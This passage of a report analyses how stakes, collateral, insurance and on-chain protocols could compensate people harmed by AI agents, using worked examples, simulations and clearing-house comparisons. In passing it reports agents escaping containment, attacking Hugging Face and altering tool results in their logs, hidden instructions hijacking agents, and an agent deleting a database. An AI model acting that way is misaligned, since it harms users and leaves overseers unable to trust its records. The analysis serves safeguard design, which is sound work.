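The second stake, $400,000, would be too large. Cutting the risk of a $200,000 loss by half a percentage point is worth only $1,000, so this stake would push the operator to spend $1,000 more than the precaution is worth. By Learned Hand's test, a precaution is worth taking only if c is less than d × L, or equivalently if c/d is less than L. A stake equal to the full loss therefore makes every worthwhile precaution pay for itself, as long as someone detects every failure. If only a quarter of failures are detected,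 the stake must be four times as large to give the operator the same incentive, which means $40,000 for the $50 check.

| Purpose | Smallest stake | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deter the $10,000 theft | G/q | $40,000 |
| Compensate the client fully | L | $200,000 |
| Make the $50 check worthwhile | c/d | $10,000 |
| Make the $2,000 precaution worthwhile | c/d | $400,000 |

A stake of $40,000 would deter the theft and pay for the $50 check, but it would leave the client $160,000 short after the accident.

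### Operators with little to lose

An operator can't lose more than it owns, whatever a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens liability law. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Shavell (2005) gives a simple version of the model in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A party with assets y chooses how much care x to take, and care lowers the probability p(x) of causing a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises

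x + p(x) × L

The party, however, minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, L)

If y is less than L, the party takes too little care. It also takes on too many risky jobs.

Suppose the operator has $40,000, and a $500 precaution would lower the chance of the $200,000 accident from 1.5% to 1%. The precaution prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but it saves the operator only $200, so the operator skips it. Without the precaution, each job causes an expected $3,000 of harm and costs the operator an expected $600. The operator would accept a job that earned it $1,000, even though the job would leave everyone together worse off.

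The problem is milder when the operator is liable only for negligence, because an operator that takes proper care then owes nothing. The $500 precaution would save the operator $600 (1.5% of $40,000), so it would be worth taking. But the operator would still accept the $1,000 job and leave the client with the remaining $2,000 of expected harm.

Operators with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell calculates that if someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

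MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that Shavell's analysis treats the cost of care as non-monetary. For an operator, care usually does cost money, such as a reviewer's wages or the price of test runs. If a failure would bankrupt the operator, the money it spends on care is partly money it would otherwise have lost to the victim. This makes care cheaper for the operator, and Shavell accepts that the operator could in theory take too much care. A locked stake largely avoids this complication because the operator can't spend it.

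A stake preserves money the operator already has so that it can pay claims, but it doesn't add to that money. A minimum stake also keeps out operators that can't raise the required amount. In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum-asset rule works only by keeping people out, since those who qualify could already lose their assets in court. Real operators can hide assets or pay them out to their owners, so locking up the money can also make them more careful.

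### Accidents, and agents that feel no loss

Hu and Chen model an agent that compares the gain from misbehaving with its stake. This reasonably describes the person or firm behind the agent, but not the program. A coding agent that misreads an instruction will delete the same database whether the stake is $10 or $10 million.

A stake can reduce accidents only by changing what people do. The operator might choose a more reliable model, restrict the agent's permissions, test the backups or pay for human review. Once it has taken every precaution that pays for itself, a larger stake doesn't lower the accident rate any further. If that rate is 1%, raising the stake from $40,000 to $200,000 raises the expected forfeit from $400 to $2,000 a job. The client gets better compensation, and the operator may turn down jobs that earn less than the harm they are likely to cause, but the jobs it accepts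 are no safer.

Sometimes the operator can't fix the cause. If the fault is in the model, the model provider may be able to correct it cheaply, but the operator's stake gives the provider no direct reason to. The provider loses money only if the operator switches to a competitor or has a contract that passes the loss on, which standard contracts mostly prevent. The formula c/d therefore has to apply to whoever can take the precaution.

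An accident is often hard to tell from a theft, since a dishonest operator can blame the software. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues use a rule that slashes the stake for any proven violation, whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove intent. The rule also makes careful operators pay for accidents that are only bad luck, so they have to charge enough to cover those losses.

### The cost of locked capital

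If an operator could earn a yearly return r elsewhere, locking a stake S for t days costs

S × r × t/365

Locking $1 million for one day at 8% a year costs about $219.

Insurance against the same loss can be much cheaper. If the chance of losing the $1 million is one in 10,000 that day, the expected loss is $100, and an insurer with a 50% loading would charge $150. An operator that posted its own stake would bear the $219 cost of locking the money plus the $100 expected loss, a total of $319. The cost of locking the money doesn't depend on how likely the loss is, but the premium falls with the risk. At this loading, insurance is cheaper when the daily chance of the loss is below about one in 2,300.

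The insurer can charge less because the same capital backs many operators. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million on a given day. More than three would suffer the loss on about one day in 260,000. Holding a $3 million reserve costs $658 a day, or 66 cents per operator. The calculation fails if one fault can affect many operators at once.

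A stake also costs much more than insurance when the risk lasts a year. In an example from Shavell, a party has a 1% chance of causing harm, and $500,000 of insurance priced at the expected loss costs $5,000. Locking up $500,000 as a stake for a year at 8% would cost $40,000, even if nothing went wrong.

Interest on the stake reduces this cost. If the $500,000 earned 4% in safe government debt, the net cost would be $20,000. But most stakes have to stay locked longer than the job takes, because users need time to discover a failure and make a claim. In the earlier currency example, the operator earned $2 for converting $1,000. Locking a $1,000 stake for one day would cost 22 cents, but a 30-day claim period would raise that to $6.58, more than three times the fee. Even the $300 stake would cost $1.97 over those 30 days, nearly the whole fee.

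### When full collateral drives out good operators

An operator that can't cover the cost of its stake from its fees has to raise its prices or leave. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this cost in a model of agents that choose between honest work and theft. A larger stake makes theft less attractive but also makes honest work less profitable. The paper assumes that locking up a dollar always costs less than the fee for handling a dollar. In the currency example with a 30-day lock, the cost is 0.66% and the fee is 0.2%, so the assumption fails and the honest operator would lose money on every job.

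Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has an expected loss of about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that lack that much capital but would gladly pay the $100,000 and might be careful enough with less at stake.

In the 2005 paper, he proves that the best minimum-asset requirement is below the full harm. If the requirement is lowered slightly from the full harm, the firms that newly qualify could still lose almost that whole amount, so nearly all of them will enter only if their work is worth the risk. Letting them in therefore does almost no damage and adds some useful activity.

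Suppose two firms each earn $500 a job and could cause a $200,000 loss. The first has $60,000 and fails once in 1,000 jobs, so its expected harm is $200 per job. The second has $1 million and fails once in 100 jobs, so its expected harm is $2,000 per job. Requiring a $200,000 stake excludes the first firm, which can't post that much, even though it earns more per job than the harm it is expected to cause. A $60,000 stake lets the first firm in and still keeps the second out, because the second would forfeit an average of $600 on each $500 job.

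This argument is about incentives. A $60,000 stake still leaves a victim $140,000 short, though an insurer could cover the rest. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works better than a minimum-asset rule if insurers can see how careful each party is and set premiums accordingly. Someone with $100,000 in assets gains $100 by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but would gain $500 with $500,000 of insurance priced this way. If insurers can't observe care, insurance can make the party less careful, and a minimum-asset rule may be better. For AI agents, the choice depends largely on whether the insurer can inspect logs and permissions.

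### How clearing houses divide the loss

Clearing houses in financial markets have a similar problem. When two banks agree on a trade that settles later, a clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. If one bank collapses, the clearing house still has to pay the other. It could demand enough collateral from every bank to cover the worst possible loss, but this would make trading very expensive.

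Each member of a clearing house posts initial margin, a deposit against the losses the clearing house might suffer while closing out that member's trades. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), the international standard, requires initial margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of those losses. Members also pay any losses from changes in market prices at least once a day, so that losses don't build up.

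For losses beyond the margin, clearing houses usually keep a default fund that all members pay into. The fund and any other extra resources must cover the largest loss that a single member's default would cause in "extreme but plausible" market conditions. Clearing houses that handle more complex risks, or that are systemically important in several countries, must cover the defaults of the two members that would cause the largest losses.

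These standards still apply. CPMI-IOSCO (2026), the same partnership under its current name, consulted in May on new guidance about margin and public disclosure. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CPMI and IOSCO consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026) that the proposals are not meant to add standards beyond the 2012 principles.

The same method would greatly reduce the capital that AI operators have to lock up. For example, 100 firms might each face the coding-agent losses from the first section, with a worst outcome of $5 million and a one-in-100-year value at risk of $10,000. Each firm would post a $10,000 stake, and a fund covering the two largest losses beyond those stakes would need $9.98 million.

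| | Full stake for each firm | 99% stake and shared fund |
|---|---|---|
| Stake per firm | $5,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment into the fund per firm | $0 | $99,800 |
| Total for 100 firms | $500,000,000 | $10,980,000 |

The saving is about 98%, but most of the loss now falls on other firms. Even if the fund uses the failed firm's own payment first, that firm loses at most $109,800 of a $5 million loss. On average, the other 99 firms would pay about 87% of the losses. With such a heavy tail, a 99% stake covers very little of the money at risk, and a firm has much less reason to prevent the largest accidents. A shared fund for agents would therefore need strict entry rules and regular inspections.

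A clearing house can also watch prices move against a member and demand more money the same day. An agent's underwriter often gets no such warning, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. For a payments agent, the closest equivalent is to base the stake on the loss it could cause before someone stops it, and to raise the stake before raising the agent's spending limit.

Demanding more money can create its own problems. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, points out that margin requirements rose sharply and unpredictably in March 2020 and during the 2022 crisis in UK government bonds, which gave its members and their clients little chance to plan. Agent operators could face the same difficulty if a serious failure in a popular model led every underwriter to ask for larger stakes at once.

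### When a stake is worth less than its face value

A stake covers only what it sells for after the failure. If a cryptocurrency token might fall by 60% before anyone can sell it, an operator must post $100,000 of tokens to secure $40,000. Clearing houses call this discount a haircut. CPSS-IOSCO tells them to revalue collateral at least daily and to set haircuts that allow for stressed markets.

The standard also bars members from posting their own shares or bonds, because these lose value when the member gets into trouble. An agent platform's own token has the same weakness, since news of a large failure could drive down its price just as victims make their claims. Gatta and colleagues suggest that requiring illiquid tokens could lower the cost of staking, but the clearing-house standard favours collateral that is easy to sell.

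Even a token with a stable price may not be available when a victim needs it. In an example from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a provider holds one ether to back payouts of 0.1 ether each. After ten payouts, the next claimant has to wait until the provider adds more money.

An operator can also withdraw its stake before anyone discovers the failure. Cochinescu models the chance of detection within t hours as

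1 − e^(−hλt)

where h is the number of independent observers and λ is the rate at which each one detects the failure. With one observer and Cochinescu's illustrative rate of 0.05 an hour, the stake needed to deter a $10,000 theft depends on the lock-up period:

| Stake locked for | Chance of detection by then | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26% | $38,600 |
| 24 hours | 70% | $14,300 |
| 72 hours | 97% | $10,300 |

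For deterrence alone, the short lock-up is the cheapest, at about $2.11 compared with $6.76 for 72 hours, assuming a rate of 8% a year. But it would leave nothing to compensate the 74% of victims who discover the theft later. Real failures can also go undiscovered or unreported until after even a 30-day lock-up would have ended. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip 81 days after the model submitted it, and took until August to find a security incident from January.

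Finally, an operator that loses its stake can return under a new name. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback. The identifier doesn't have to be linked to a real person or firm, so the operator can abandon it and create another. The operator still loses the slashed money but avoids much of the damage to its reputation.

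Lowering the stake for agents with good records is risky. Gatta and colleagues show that a strong reputation brings in more business, and therefore more money to steal. An operator could do hundreds of small jobs honestly, then disappear with the proceeds of one large job. The stake should grow with the money the agent controls, even if its record is perfect. Newcomers also need to post at least as much as operators with a bad record, or those operators will return as newcomers.

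An operator can also use several names at once. If a platform requires a stake only for jobs above $1,000, ten agents with a $900 job each can handle $9,000 without posting a stake. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes adding up the exposure of all agents under common control and charging for the total. Chen proves that splitting the work then saves no money, but the proof assumes that the insurer can tell which agents are under common control. That is difficult when anyone can open a digital wallet anonymously.

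Checking the operator's legal identity helps with all of these problems, because a ban can then follow the firm and a court can reach its other assets. In the bill-paying example, an underwriter that knows who the operator is might accept $15,000 and rely on the threat of $25,000 in lost business to cover the rest. An anonymous operator should have to post the full $40,000.

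## Protocols that hold stakes, judge failures and pay claims

Even a stake of the right size protects the user only if someone holds it securely, decides whether the agent failed and pays out. Researchers have proposed several protocols for these tasks, each a set of fixed rules that software largely carries out. Most are still designs or prototypes, so the evidence about them comes from simulations and small tests.

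### The Agentic Risk Standard, step by step

Hua and colleagues published the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026. Chandler Fang, a co-author whose start-up hosts the open-source code, told Lichtenberg the paper was a "first step".

Suppose a user wants an operator's agent to convert $1,000 into Canadian dollars. The user and the operator first negotiate the task, the fee, the test for success and the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes. Each then signs the final agreement's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Every later message must carry the same hash, so neither side can rely on a different version.

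Money then moves on two separate tracks. On the fee track, the user locks the fee in escrow, the operator submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the fee goes to the operator or back to the user. A fee-only job, such as making a slide deck, needs nothing else. A job with entrusted funds also has a funds track:

1. The operator asks an underwriter to cover the release of the $1,000.
2. The underwriter either refuses or names a premium and the collateral it wants from the operator.
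3. The user pays the premium, and the operator locks up the collateral.
4. The user's side approves the release, and the agent receives the $1,000.
5. The agent makes the conversion, and the operator submits evidence such as a bank receipt.

The job stops if the underwriter refuses, the user rejects the premium, or the operator won't post collateral. The user can override this, but a human has to sign the override and accept the whole risk, even if an AI assistant has handled everything else. If the job is cancelled before the release, the operator gets its collateral back, and the agreement determines whether the user gets the premium back.

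The rules don't settle whether the user is covered if the operator refuses to post collateral and the user goes ahead anyway. The user pays the premium before the operator posts collateral, and the formal test for whether cover is in force checks only that the underwriter approved and the user paid. The test therefore implies that the user is covered, but the override implies that they are not. The agreement should say which applies and who keeps the premium.

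When a person hires the agent directly, either that person or the underwriter can approve the release. When an AI assistant acts for the person, the assistant must approve it, and so must either the person or the underwriter. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without asking the person again, although the person must already have authorised the premium. The underwriter is a weaker safeguard if the policy limit is far below the sum released, because it doesn't bear losses above the limit.

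After the job, the evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement and records a pass or a fail. If the policy covers the failure, the user can file a claim, which the underwriter pays up to the limit. The operator also loses some or all of its collateral if the collateral rules penalise that failure, as they might for an unauthorised transfer. If the policy doesn't cover the failure, the operator gets its collateral back. Payment of a claim is automatic only if the underwriter has locked its own money in a vault beforehand; otherwise, the user relies on the underwriter's promise to pay.

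### Setting the collateral and the premium

The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use a simple model in which an imperfect underwriter estimates the probability of failure as

p̂ = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp

Here p is the true probability, fn is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones, and fp is the rate at which it mistakes good jobs for bad ones. The collateral D rises with the estimate along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

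D = M / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m)))

M is the sum entrusted to the agent. The midpoint m is the estimate at which the collateral reaches half of M, and the steepness s controls how sharply it rises around that point. The premium is

Π = p̂ × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

where λ is the loading. A premium with no loading is called fair because it equals the underwriter's estimate of what it will pay out on average.

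For a $1,000 job with an estimated failure probability of 15%, a midpoint of 0.20 and a steepness of 10, the collateral is $1,000/(1 + e^0.5), or about $378. The underwriter covers the other $622 with its own money, so a fair premium is 15% of that, or about $93. The following table changes only the estimated failure probability.

| Estimated failure probability | Collateral | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
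| 0.05% | $120 | $0.44 |
| 5% | $182 | $41 |
| 15% | $378 | $93 |
| 20% | $500 | $100 |
| 30% | $731 | $81 |
| 50% | $953 | $24 |

Above 20%, the premium falls as the agent gets riskier, because the operator's collateral replaces the underwriter's money.

The collateral depends on how likely the agent is to fail, but the stake needed to deter a theft depends on the thief's gain and the chance of detection. An operator with an estimated failure rate of one in 2,000 would post $120 but could steal $1,000. The model is reasonable for accidents, but an underwriter that also worries about theft would need a minimum collateral based on the sum entrusted.

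The model also assumes that every failure costs exactly M, so no loss can exceed the entrusted funds. This makes the worst loss on a single job easy to calculate, but it leaves out losses from a missed house purchase, a bet with borrowed money or damage to someone else's systems.

### The 5,000-job simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with a median value of about $55 and an average of about $112. They set the average failure probability at 15% to test the system rather than to match real agents.

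Each simulated user estimates an operator's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some random error, and buys cover if the expected loss exceeds the premium. Operators agree to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount is negligible and 10% of the time when it equals the full sum. If an operator refuses, the user goes ahead without cover half the time.

In the $1,000 example, the user buys cover if they think the agent will fail more than 9.3% of the time. There is then about a 60% chance that the operator posts the $378, a 20% chance that the job goes ahead uncovered and a 20% chance that it is cancelled.

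With a perfectly accurate underwriter, doubling the premium by raising the loading from 0 to 1 cut adoption from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' losses were 61% lower at a loading of 0 and 24% lower at a loading of 1. In the example, the premium would rise to $187, so a user who correctly estimated a 15% failure rate would no longer buy.

These loss reductions overstate the benefit because they exclude premiums. Cover on the $1,000 job removes an expected loss of $150, but the user pays $93 for it and saves only $57 on average. That saving comes from the operator, which forfeits $378 in 15% of jobs. A real operator would have to recover the $57 through its fee, which is impossible if the fee is $2. Cover can still be worth buying for a user who can't afford to lose $1,000.

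Underwriting also prevented 12% to 23% of failures in these runs, mainly by stopping jobs. That share rose to about 40% when the underwriter wrongly rated nearly every job as dangerous. It then required almost full collateral, which under the simulation's rules would cancel about 45% of jobs, good and bad alike. Fewer failures therefore do not always mean that the underwriter is screening well.

At zero loading, the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412. Hua and colleagues conclude that the fair premium was too low to cover the largest losses, but their formulas imply that it was sufficient on average. With accurate estimates and no loading, the premium is p × (M − D), which equals the expected payout for every job, whatever its size and whoever buys cover. The deficit was therefore bad luck. A rough calculation from the simulation's distributions puts the standard deviation of the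 final balance at 1,500 to 2,000, so a deficit of this size is not unusual.

Luck probably also explains much of the improvement at a loading of 10%, where the balance was 3,419. With the midpoint and steepness used above, that loading would add at most about 2,500 on average, but the balance rose by 4,831.

An underwriter that prices risk correctly still needs capital to survive a streak of bad luck. It also needs a loading, a margin charged above expected losses, because an underwriter that only breaks even on average will eventually exhaust any fixed reserve. One simulated run can't show how much capital or loading is enough.

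The balance of −67,483, by contrast, arose because the underwriter missed all the risk in that run, so it estimated every failure probability at zero and charged nothing. Raising the loading would not have helped, since any percentage of zero is zero. The expected loss was about 61,000, so most of the deficit was systematic, and more capital would only have delayed insolvency. Adoption reached 82% because the cover was free. In runs like this, users' losses fell by up to 91%, but only if we assume that the underwriter keeps paying claims after it goes bankrupt.

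Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is the hard part and that the mechanics of settlement are easier. Their simulation can't test whether settlement is easier, because it reveals the true outcome of every job, which a real evaluator would have to work out.

### Insurers that stake on an agent's behalf

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the operator has to find the collateral itself. Hu and Chen would instead let the operator pay an insurer to post most of the stake. In return for taking the risk, the insurer could read the agent's private logs, which the operator could not publish without exposing customers' data. The agent might run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program is running. Hu and Chen acknowledge that this hardware has security flaws.

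Insurers would compete on premiums. An insurer that inspects agents well could charge safe ones less, and any insurer that misjudges them would lose its own money. Insurers could also specialise, with one testing whether attackers can trick the underlying model and another checking the spending limits on the agent's wallet. Each would issue a certificate, and a "master" insurer would rely on both when it posts the final stake. This works only if the specialists also lose money when a certificate turns out to be wrong, because otherwise they have a reason to approve anyone who pays.

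A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond, and the insurer pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can escalate by posting a further bond, which the insurer has to match. A verifier then decides, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Hu and Chen expect insurers to pay valid claims immediately to avoid these losses, so that the expensive verifier rarely has to act.

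Their proof gives the condition for a user to escalate a valid claim as

2L + B > F

where L is the loss, B is the bond and F is the verifier's fee. The condition is too weak, because the calculation counts the compensation as a gain without subtracting the loss it replaces. It also charges the winner the fee, which contradicts the rule that the loser pays. If the winner did pay, the condition should be L + B > F. With a $1,000 loss, a $100 bond and a $1,500 fee, Hu and Chen's condition holds, but the user would spend $1,500 to recover $1,100.

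If the loser pays and the verifier never makes a mistake, every user with a valid claim should escalate. If the verifier can make mistakes, a user with a small valid claim may lose money on average by escalating. With a $100 bond and a $300 fee, a user who has lost $1,000 gains on average from escalating if the chance of winning is above 27%, but a user who has lost $50 needs a chance above 73%. An insurer could therefore refuse many small valid claims and expect users to give up.

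The insurer is also a poor choice to judge the claim first, because it holds the logs and saves money by denying the claim. Hu and Chen count the insurer's reputation as a deterrent, but they list collusion between insurers and agents as an open problem.

### What ERC-8004 does with stakes

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the Ethereum standard for agent identities and feedback, also proposes a Validation Registry to record checks of an agent's work. Validators could be people who put up a stake and run the job again, or software that checks a cryptographic proof.

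Under the later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the agent's owner or operator sends a request that names a validator and points to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a number from 0 (fail) to 100 (pass), and can use the values in between for partial results. It can reply again later, for example to make a provisional verdict final.

The registry only stores these verdicts. It doesn't hold stakes, slash anyone or pay claims, and the text puts slashing "outside the scope of this registry". In the example of rerunning a job, the stake belongs to the validator, so it would not necessarily compensate the user. Only the agent's side can request a verdict, so a user who has lost money can't request one, while an operator can choose a lenient validator. An underwriter that relies on these verdicts should therefore choose the validator itself.

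The Validation Registry also isn't in use with real money, as far as public records show. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated in April, lists it only on test networks. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues found no live deployment on the three blockchains they studied up to May.

The identity and feedback registries are live, but they contain little that an underwriter could use. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one service address. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. Manipulating a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains, so a good rating does not justify accepting less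 collateral.

Developers can add staking on top of the registry. In the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer describes AgentChain, in which a worker locks collateral and anyone can challenge its result. Each round of a dispute narrows the disagreement to a smaller part of the computation, and 11 rounds are enough to find one faulty step among four billion. The protocol then slashes the loser.

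This can prove that a worker didn't run the program it promised to run, but it doesn't show whether an agent did its job well. A model can run exactly as promised and still send $1,000 to the wrong account. Running the job again has a similar weakness, because a language model may give a different answer the second time even if nobody cheated.

### Keeping evidence that nobody can rewrite

An evaluator usually depends on the operator's logs, which the agent may be able to change. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

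Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues use software that makes later changes to a log of actions detectable. After recording each action, the software sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. It also posts a hash to a blockchain every ten records or 30 seconds. If anyone later edits the log, it no longer matches these hashes. This adds less than 80 milliseconds per action and costs under one cent per session.

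After a user files a claim, the operator has three days to hand over the log. If the log is missing or doesn't match, the user wins automatically. Operators therefore gain nothing by destroying evidence, but an honest operator whose server has crashed can also lose money.

Matching hashes prove only that the log hasn't changed since the software recorded it. The design depends on the operator having installed the software properly and on the entries being true when recorded. The log also omits some effects of an action. For example, if the agent runs a general command on a computer, the log can record whether the user approved the command, but not everything it did.

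Evidence is stronger when it comes from someone other than the operator. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts evidence into four grades, which determine how a claim is settled.

| Who can vouch for the record | How the claim is settled |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by replaying the action from public data | Paid unless someone disputes it |
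| The provider of the affected system, by signing the record | Paid unless someone disputes it |
| The operator's own software | Arbitration |
| Only the person making the claim | The contract's default rule |

In the PocketOS case, a signed record from Railway, which hosted the deleted database, would have reached the second grade. The researchers' tests reached only the third, because they controlled every system involved.

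### Measuring the loss

The Recourse protocol tries to repair damage before it pays anything. If an agent deletes a database, the software first restores a backup. It then calculates a payment for the remaining loss, using a formula agreed in advance. At hypothetical rates of 50 cents per lost row and $2 per minute of downtime, the payment would be $400 for a deletion that left 400 rows missing and took 100 minutes to repair.

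The formula avoids arguments over the value of a database after the loss, but it may miss much of the harm. Recourse also excludes leaked data, reputational damage and irreversible transfers. It would suit the Replit and PocketOS deletions much better than a currency agent's payment to the wrong account.

In one simulated database test, Recourse left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 for a system that only repaired damage. Just over half of the improvement came from blocking risky actions, which prevented 1,332 units of harm, and payments covered the other 1,198. An ordinary escrow company applying the same rules got the same result. The blockchain's advantage is that the operator can't refuse to release the money, which matters only if the user doesn't trust whoever would otherwise hold it.

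### Claims that nobody checks

Recourse pays well-documented claims automatically unless someone disputes them within a set period. This is cheap, but it depends on watchers who have a reason to look. A watcher posts a bond to dispute a claim, loses it if the claim was valid, and wins the claimant's bond if it was false. Disputing is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

(g + c/b) / (1 + g)

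where b is the claimant's bond, g is the watcher's bond as a multiple of b, and c is the cost of checking. If both bonds are $100 and checking costs $20, the watcher needs to be more than 60% sure. If checking costs $100, no dispute can be profitable, so false claims will go through. Larger bonds would fix this but would also discourage honest users with small claims.

Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated what happens when nobody challenges inflated claims. Uncompensated harm rose about fivefold, from 3,782 to 18,853 units. When dishonest challengers captured half of the disputes, 58% of claims were wrongly rejected. These are worst cases with simulated opponents, so they show how the protocol could fail but not how often it would.

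An underwriter with money at stake has a direct reason to check every claim. It also has a reason to reject valid ones, so the user needs a way to appeal to someone else.

### Outcomes that people judge differently

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system covers only promises that software can check, such as never sending money to account 183509, and not vaguer ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes.

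The overall detection rate of 63.6% combines three collections of tests, on which the software's performance varied widely. It caught 93% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. It caught only 18% of the runs with violations in τ³-bench, where agents handle customer service under many detailed rules, and three of the eight such runs in a set of office tasks.

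The AgentDojo figure is also higher than an operator could expect in practice, because the researchers wrote promises for known attacks. One promise banned messages with the phishing link used in the test, which an operator couldn't do before the attacker had created the link. Detection in τ³-bench rose to 60% with better records of what users had approved, and that figure is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

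The labels used as correct answers were also uncertain. Three language models labelled the customer-service and office runs by majority vote. Their verdict matched that of two human reviewers in 27 of 30 sampled customer-service runs and 24 of 30 sampled office runs. The reviewers also had to resolve disagreements between themselves. Any protocol that automatically slashes stakes turns some of these disagreements into financial losses.

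Clearer instructions make failures easier to judge. Hua and colleagues suggest combining the Agentic Risk Standard with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records what a user authorised in a signed "mandate". An evaluator can then compare the purchase with the mandate, though people could still dispute whether a purchase satisfies a broad one such as "buy a good laptop".

Recourse sends unclear cases to arbitration through services such as Kleros, an online court that selects jurors according to how much of its token they have staked. Kleros rewards jurors who vote with the majority. This works well when the facts are clear, because each juror expects the others to vote for the truth. But in an ambiguous case, jurors have a reason to guess how the others will vote.

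Voting by token holders has produced disputed results. In March 2025, holders of a token called UMA settled a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the US, although no deal had been signed. Traders blamed one holder with about a quarter of the votes. For a large claim, a named arbitrator with relevant expertise and no stake in the outcome is safer.

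### Manipulated agents and staged losses

Suppose a user hides an instruction in a document, the agent obeys it and breaks a promise, and the user claims the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues would pay, because they argue that an agent should keep its promises whatever anyone tells it to do. Paying in this case lets users earn money by attacking agents, though the rule is sensible when a stranger planted the instruction.

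The problem is worse if each violation pays a fixed amount, because a user could trick the agent into deleting a worthless file and collect the same payout as someone who had lost a valuable one. Limiting payment to the proven loss removes most of the gain from doing this, but requires measuring the loss. A policy can also exclude violations that the claimant caused, but then the evaluator has to establish who wrote the hidden instruction.

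Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that an operator could also attack its own agent by opening sessions under other names, triggering violations and paying its reserve back to itself before real users claim. The fund would then have no money left to pay those users' valid claims.

A user and an operator can also collude to cheat the underwriter. In the $1,000 example, suppose one person controls both sides and has the agent send the money to another account they own. The operator's $378 of forfeited collateral goes to the user, so the same person still has it. The underwriter pays the other $622, which leaves a profit of $529 after the $93 premium.

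The fraud is most profitable for an operator with an excellent record. At an estimated failure rate of 0.05%, the underwriter would charge 44 cents and pay out $880. Full collateral would remove the profit, but it would also leave the underwriter with nothing to insure. Underwriters can instead verify who the parties are, delay large payments and limit new customers to small sums.

### Slashing the wrong operator

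If real failures are rare, most of the failures a check reports can be false alarms, even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent breaks a promise once in 1,000 runs, and an automatic check detects 79.8% of violations and wrongly flags 7.4% of the other runs, the rates that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues measured with structured records. Over those 1,000 runs, the check will probably find the real violation but will also flag about 74 runs that had none, so about 99% of the violations it reports would be false.

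If the judge checks only runs that users challenge, and half of those contain real violations, about 92% of the violations it reports would be real. Automatic slashing is therefore much safer after a complaint than during routine monitoring.

Most of the false alarms came from missing context. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The software reported a violation because the address wasn't on its list of permitted recipients, although a person reading the request would have cleared the agent.

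An automatic finding should freeze the stake, and a person should review the finding before anyone transfers a large sum. The review delays compensation and keeps the operator's capital locked for longer. An underwriter can spare the user this delay by paying a clear loss at once and recovering the money from the stake later. The underwriter is best able to bear the wait, but this arrangement works only if the policy requires prompt payment and the underwriter has enough cash.

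A wrongly slashed operator may also have a legal claim to get its money back. The protocol's verdict doesn't normally prevent a lawsuit unless the parties agreed to binding arbitration, and even then courts can set aside an award obtained by fraud. But software can't reverse a payment that has reached an anonymous wallet, so an operator may win in court and still recover nothing.

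## How insurance for agents is priced, limited and excluded

Few of these protocols handle real money yet, so an operator that wants cover in late 2026 has to rely on ordinary insurance. The operator's existing policies may cover some of what an agent does, and a few insurers sell policies written for agents. Either way, the policy's wording determines how much of a large loss the insurer pays.

### How a policy divides a loss

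The trigger is the event that obliges the insurer to pay. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, while policies written for agents use a broader trigger. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim claims later, whereas a claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive during the year. An operator that lets a claims-made policy lapse can therefore lose its cover for a failure nobody has discovered yet.

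Once a loss exceeds the deductible, the insurer pays the rest up to the limit. Most policies have one limit for each event and another for the whole year. A sublimit is a lower limit for one kind of loss, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss from coverage.

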